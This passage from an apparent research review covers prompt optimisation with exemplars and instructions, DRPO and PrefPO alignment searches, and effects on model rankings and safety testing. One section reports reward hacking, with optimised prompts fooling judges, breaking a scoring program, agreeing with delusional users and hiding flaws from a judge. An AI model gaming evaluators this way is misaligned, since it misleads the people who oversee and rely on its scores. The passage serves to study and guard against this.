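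These recommendations are more compatible than they seem, because DeepSeek and OpenAI are mainly concerned with whether the model solves the problem, while Anthropic puts format and tone first. A developer might reasonably use no exemplars for a mathematics problem and three for a customer reply in a house style. The advice does not establish whether exemplars improve accuracy on a particular task, and the experiments that found exemplars harmful to reasoning models tested models from the first half of 2025.

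### Letting the search choose zero exemplars

A developer does not have to settle the general question before starting a search. If the set of possible prompts includes an empty exemplar list, as in CAPO, every instruction-only prompt is also a candidate in the joint search. With unlimited evaluations and no noise, the best joint prompt could not be worse than the best instruction alone:

max over (I, E) of the score ≥ max over I of the score with E empty

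In practice, the larger search can do worse because it uses part of its budget on exemplars. It can also choose exemplars by chance. Suppose a search tests five prompts without exemplars and 27 with them, and all 32 are equally good. If the errors in their scores are independent and have the same distribution, the winner will contain exemplars 27/32, or 84%, of the time. A search that returns exemplars is therefore only weak evidence that they help.

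A better procedure is to keep the best prompt with exemplars and the best one without, and compare them on new questions. If exactly one of them is right on 10% of questions, and one is three percentage points more accurate overall, it takes about 440 questions for that gap to equal two standard errors. With fewer questions, a developer may be unable to tell which is more accurate and have to choose the cheaper one, which will often be the prompt without exemplars.

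The three possible meanings of DeepSeek's warning call for different comparisons:

| Question | Prompts to compare |
|---|---|
| Do exemplars add anything? | The best prompt without exemplars and the best with them |
| Does poor choice do harm? | Random, most similar and validation-selected exemplars, in equal numbers and of similar length |
| Does long reasoning do harm? | The same exemplar questions with answers only, brief reasoning and long reasoning |

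For the first comparison, two separate searches should optimise the instruction, one for prompts with exemplars and one for prompts without, because the best instruction may differ. Both searches should use the same labelled questions and the same number of calls to the target model. Tokens should be counted separately, since exemplars make each call longer.

All the prompts should state the required output format, and the scoring program should accept any clear answer. Otherwise, exemplars may appear to improve reasoning when they only make answers easier to extract, which is the error Cheng and colleagues found. A developer whose system needs a strict format should score compliance with it separately.

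The model version, reasoning-effort setting and limit on output length should also stay the same. Recording the number of reasoning tokens is useful, because brief exemplars might lead the model to reason less and long ones might leave less room for its reasoning. If developers cannot set the temperature to zero, they need to run each prompt several times. Repeating the whole search also matters, because one lucky or unlucky set of exemplars could otherwise decide the result.

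## Prompt search for alignment and safety testing

Nearly every search so far scored prompts on questions with one right answer. Developers also care about how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or indicates when it lacks the information to answer. These cases have no answer key, so the score usually comes from a second model, the judge, which rates responses or picks the better of two. There is less evidence on instructions and exemplars for these cases. The search can also favour prompts that score well only because of the judge's mistakes.

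### DRPO: exemplars first, then the system prompt

Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*, use prompt search to align a model without changing its weights. Their method, DRPO, optimises exemplars and a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes every query. It is a staged search that starts with the exemplars:

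1. **Collect exemplars.** Start with 16 queries and answers. Half of the queries are harmful requests and half ask for information. Three come from URIAL, an alignment prompt written by people, and GPT-4 Turbo generated the other 13.
2. **Improve the answers.** GPT-4 Turbo rates each answer, comments on it and rewrites it, five times in all. The query stays the same.
3. **Search for a system prompt.** Start from a line such as "You are a helpful assistant". In each of 20 steps, the target model answers a query with the two most similar exemplars in its prompt. GPT-4 Turbo rates the responses and revises the system prompt, and the search keeps the best two versions.

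Rewriting suits these exemplars because an open-ended answer, unlike a worked sum, can improve gradually. But the second step does not use the target model, so an exemplar counts as better if the judge prefers its answer, whether or not it helps the target model. All models therefore share the same exemplars, and only the system prompt is specific to each model.

By the paper's formulas, the search takes only 176 calls for the exemplars and 380 for a system prompt. It needs so few because it tests each candidate system prompt on a single response, which makes the ranking of candidates very noisy.

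### Choosing the criteria for each query

DRPO's judge does not rate every response on the same criteria. For each query, it first picks two to five from a list of 14, which includes factuality, empathy and acknowledging limitations, or proposes new ones. It then rates the response from 1 to 5 on each. With m criteria, the score is

R = (r₁ + … + rₘ) / m

Suppose a user asks for today's weather and the model invents a forecast. A judge using a fixed list of criteria might rate the response 3 for helpfulness, 5 for clarity, 1 for factuality, 3 for depth, 4 for engagement and 5 for safety, an average of 3.5. If the judge instead picks the criteria and gives 3 for helpfulness, 1 for factuality and 1 for limitations, the average is 1.7, and the judge's comments focus on the invented forecast.

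In a test with Mistral 7B Instruct, the final score was 4.06 with chosen criteria, 4.02 with a fixed list for the system prompt, and 3.86 with a fixed list for both parts.

Singla and colleagues instruct the optimiser model to mention limitations such as having no access to real-time data. The search therefore did not have to find the advice about the model's limitations, although they present it as a response to a weakness that DRPO discovered.

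### DRPO's results

The main test has 800 questions. A version of GPT-4 Turbo rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and the table gives the average. An eighth model, GPT-4, scored 4.24 with a basic prompt.

| Model | Basic prompt | URIAL | DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.10 | 3.56 | 4.06 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.66 | 3.78 | 4.06 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.02 | 3.97 | 4.23 |
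| Llama 2 70B Chat | 4.07 | 4.17 | 4.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.83 | 3.78 | 3.88 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4.07 | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.14 | 4.21 | 4.55 |

DRPO scored highest with all seven models. Singla and colleagues also report that base models with DRPO outperform their tuned versions. This is true of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B when the tuned version has only a basic prompt, but not of Llama 3 8B, where the base model scored 3.88 and the tuned one 4.07. When both versions use DRPO, the tuned one matches or beats the base model in all three pairs.

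URIAL's scores for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B Instruct are identical on all five criteria, so one set is probably a copying error.

The gains were mainly in style. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 1.03 points for engagement and 0.77 for depth, but at most 0.12 on each of the other criteria. Versions of GPT-4 Turbo both guided the search and graded the test, and the search criteria included all five test criteria, so the scores may partly reflect that model's biases. The benchmark also has 200 safety questions, but Singla and colleagues left out those scores because every method did well. The study therefore does not show that DRPO makes a model safer.

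To measure the contribution of each part, they removed one at a time:

| Model | Neither part | System prompt only | Exemplars only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.10 | not reported | 4.04 | 4.06 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.66 | 3.67 | 4.04 | 4.06 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.02 | 3.63 | 4.17 | 4.23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.14 | 4.34 | 4.42 | 4.55 |

Exemplars contributed more than the instruction, as in Wan and colleagues' experiments from the same year. With exemplars in place, the optimised system prompt added only 0.02 to 0.13 points. The comparison somewhat favours exemplars, because DRPO optimised the system prompt to work with them, and no version searched for the best system prompt without them.

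*RIDE* (2025), which restyles exemplars for the same purpose, also provides evidence that they help. With its exemplars, the base version of Mistral 7B outscored Mistral 7B Instruct on three datasets. DRPO had already improved this model, so the result does not show whether newer models need exemplars to behave well.

### PrefPO: preferences without exemplars

Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, optimise only the instruction and replace ratings with choices between two sets of outputs. The developer supplies a starting instruction and a description of good output. The search then repeats three steps:

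1. Draw two instructions at random from a pool, and run the target model with each.
2. Show the outputs, but not the instructions, to a judge model, which picks the better set and comments on how to improve.
3. Have an optimiser model rewrite the losing instruction using those comments, and add the new version to the pool.

The idea is that a judge can compare two outputs more reliably than it can score each one accurately. Hiding the instructions makes the judge assess only the outputs.

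With GPT-4o as the target and GPT-5 as judge and optimiser, PrefPO averaged 87.5% on nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks when the judge had the correct answers to the training questions. MIPROv2, which also searches exemplars, averaged 87.3%, and GEPA averaged 87.0%. Without those answers, PrefPO averaged 83.9%, scoring about the same on six tasks but 8.5 to 14.1 points lower on the other three.

Accuracy fell most on working out what a pronoun refers to, from 81.8% to 67.7%. GPT-5 scored only 72.0% on that task, so it probably often could not identify the right output. A prompt with three worked examples and no search scored 85.6%, more than any of the optimisers. PrefPO got its best results on this task when it started from such prompts, although the final instruction often contained no examples.

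### How a search exploits its judge

A search keeps any change that raises the score, including one that works only because the judge is wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several cases from prompt optimisation for contract review and code assessment. In one, the judge favoured explanations with certain keywords, and the optimiser model wrote an instruction for the target to begin every explanation with a stock passage full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the target was no more precise at identifying faults.

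A scoring program can be just as easy to exploit. In another of Wahi's cases, an optimiser replaced a judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The program could no longer read the judge's output and silently recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. These default scores happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search selected the broken prompt.

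Singhal and colleagues looked for similar behaviour on 148 writing tasks with rules that a program can check. TextGrad, for example, changed a request for at least 50 sentences to one for exactly 65, which makes passing more likely but needlessly restricts the answer. A judge model flagged such tricks in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. It also flagged 13% of the original prompts, and no human checked its decisions, so the difference between the methods is more informative than either rate.

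In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used GEPA to optimise prompts for Qwen3-30B-A3B on tasks with deliberately flawed scores. They also calculated a second score to measure what they actually wanted. The table shows three of their highest-scoring prompts, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Exploit | Flawed score | True score | Exploit used when possible |
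|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, half with a black square beside a wrong answer | Choose the marked answer | 0.89 | 0.39 | 100% |
| Replies to users with delusional ideas | Agree with users who trust AI | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Linking words through common phrases | Hide flaws from the judge | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

These prompts came from runs in which the optimiser model was explicitly asked to look for exploits, so they show how far the two scores can diverge but not how often they do.

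The instructions usually described the exploit openly. The instruction for word chains told the target to call every link valid and never express doubt. When Biddulph and Carroll had a model delete such passages, the true score rose and the exploit became less common. A reviewer can therefore catch many of these problems by reading the prompt.

They did not optimise exemplars, which might be harder to review than instructions. A few conversations in which the model agrees with trusting users and corrects sceptical ones could teach the same behaviour without stating it. Wahi limits exemplars more strictly than instructions because an exemplar can overfit by copying a training case. Each new exemplar must replace names and dates, avoid copied sentences and state the principle it illustrates.

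Wahi rewrote a code judge's scoring guide four times, but none of the rewrites increased the judge's agreement with the reference ratings. Requiring the judge to give reasons before its score raised the number of exact matches from 23 to 28 out of 54. This is only weak evidence that requiring reasons helps, because the original guide had achieved 25 matches and a model had produced most of the reference ratings.

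### Model rankings change with the prompt

Prompt search also affects comparisons between models. Most benchmarks give every model the same prompt, which may suit some models better than others. *Optimization before Evaluation*, first published in July 2025 by researchers at SAP and Stanford, tested how much this matters. It used five unnamed models from 2024, three closed and two open, on three public benchmarks and five business tasks, such as answering questions about products and extracting data from delivery notes.

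The study optimised instructions on all eight tasks, and both instructions and exemplars on the three public ones. It compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the order stays the same, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if the order reverses. The average tau was 0.23 after optimising instructions and 0.36 after optimising both.

The largest change was in data extraction, where an optimised instruction raised Model B's score from 24.6% to 73.1% and moved it from last place to second. With the original prompt, the model had sometimes returned empty values, so its low score reflected a failure to follow the instructions more than an inability to read the documents.

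Some of the other changes in rank are less convincing. On GSM8K, the models' starting scores were within 4.3 points of one another, and each had a standard error of about two points. For the database-query task, the test set included all the examples used in the search. The study also ran each search only once.

The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent. The paper also has scores for MMLU, but they mostly repeat the GSM8K figures and are unusable.

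| Model | Original prompt | Random exemplars added | Instruction optimised | Both optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83.3 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 86.0 |
| B | 85.0 | 88.7 | 89.7 | 93.0 |
| C | 80.7 | 92.7 | 85.7 | 82.3 |
| D | 81.3 | 92.0 | 93.0 | 94.7 |
| E | 81.3 | 92.7 | 88.7 | 88.3 |

Models A, C and E did best with random exemplars and no search. Some of the gains probably come from formatting, as in Cheng and colleagues' mathematics tests. In one case, a response gave the correct answer of 91 trees but ended with "after 10 years", and the scoring program marked it wrong because it took 10 as the answer.

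### What this means for safety tests

A safety test may check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack. If the model fails with one fixed prompt, it may lack the ability, or the prompt may have failed to bring it out. None of these experiments measured a dangerous capability, so it is unknown how much safety tests with a fixed prompt understate such capabilities.

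*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines the goal of capability elicitation as estimating what a model could do with improvements comparable to those a motivated bad actor would make. It lists prompting techniques among these improvements, along with fine-tuning and more computation per answer, but describes the right amount of effort as an open question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that specifically names prompt optimisation. The paper also calls for more detail about the resources attackers are assumed to have. Neither definition separates instructions from exemplars.

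On GSM8K, taking the best of the four prompts for each model gives an average score 9.5 points above the original prompt and 4.1 above the optimised instruction. Picking the best by test score exaggerates both gaps, but an evaluator who optimised only the instruction would probably still have underestimated several models. Joint search alone was not enough either, since for three models it did worse than random exemplars. An evaluator could try each part separately and both together.

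Exemplars also make it harder to compare the tester with an attacker. Worked solutions to a dangerous task may be harder to obtain than a good instruction, and they may supply part of what the test is meant to measure. Reporting results with and without exemplars would show how much the score depends on them.

An optimised prompt can show that someone could make a model deceive users, but not how often the model does so in ordinary use. Tests that measure how often this happens should use prompts that resemble those the model will receive.

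If a judge scores the test, optimisation can also make a model look more capable than it is, as the word-chain prompt did by hiding flaws. Experts, or at least a judge not used in the search, should therefore check the final responses.
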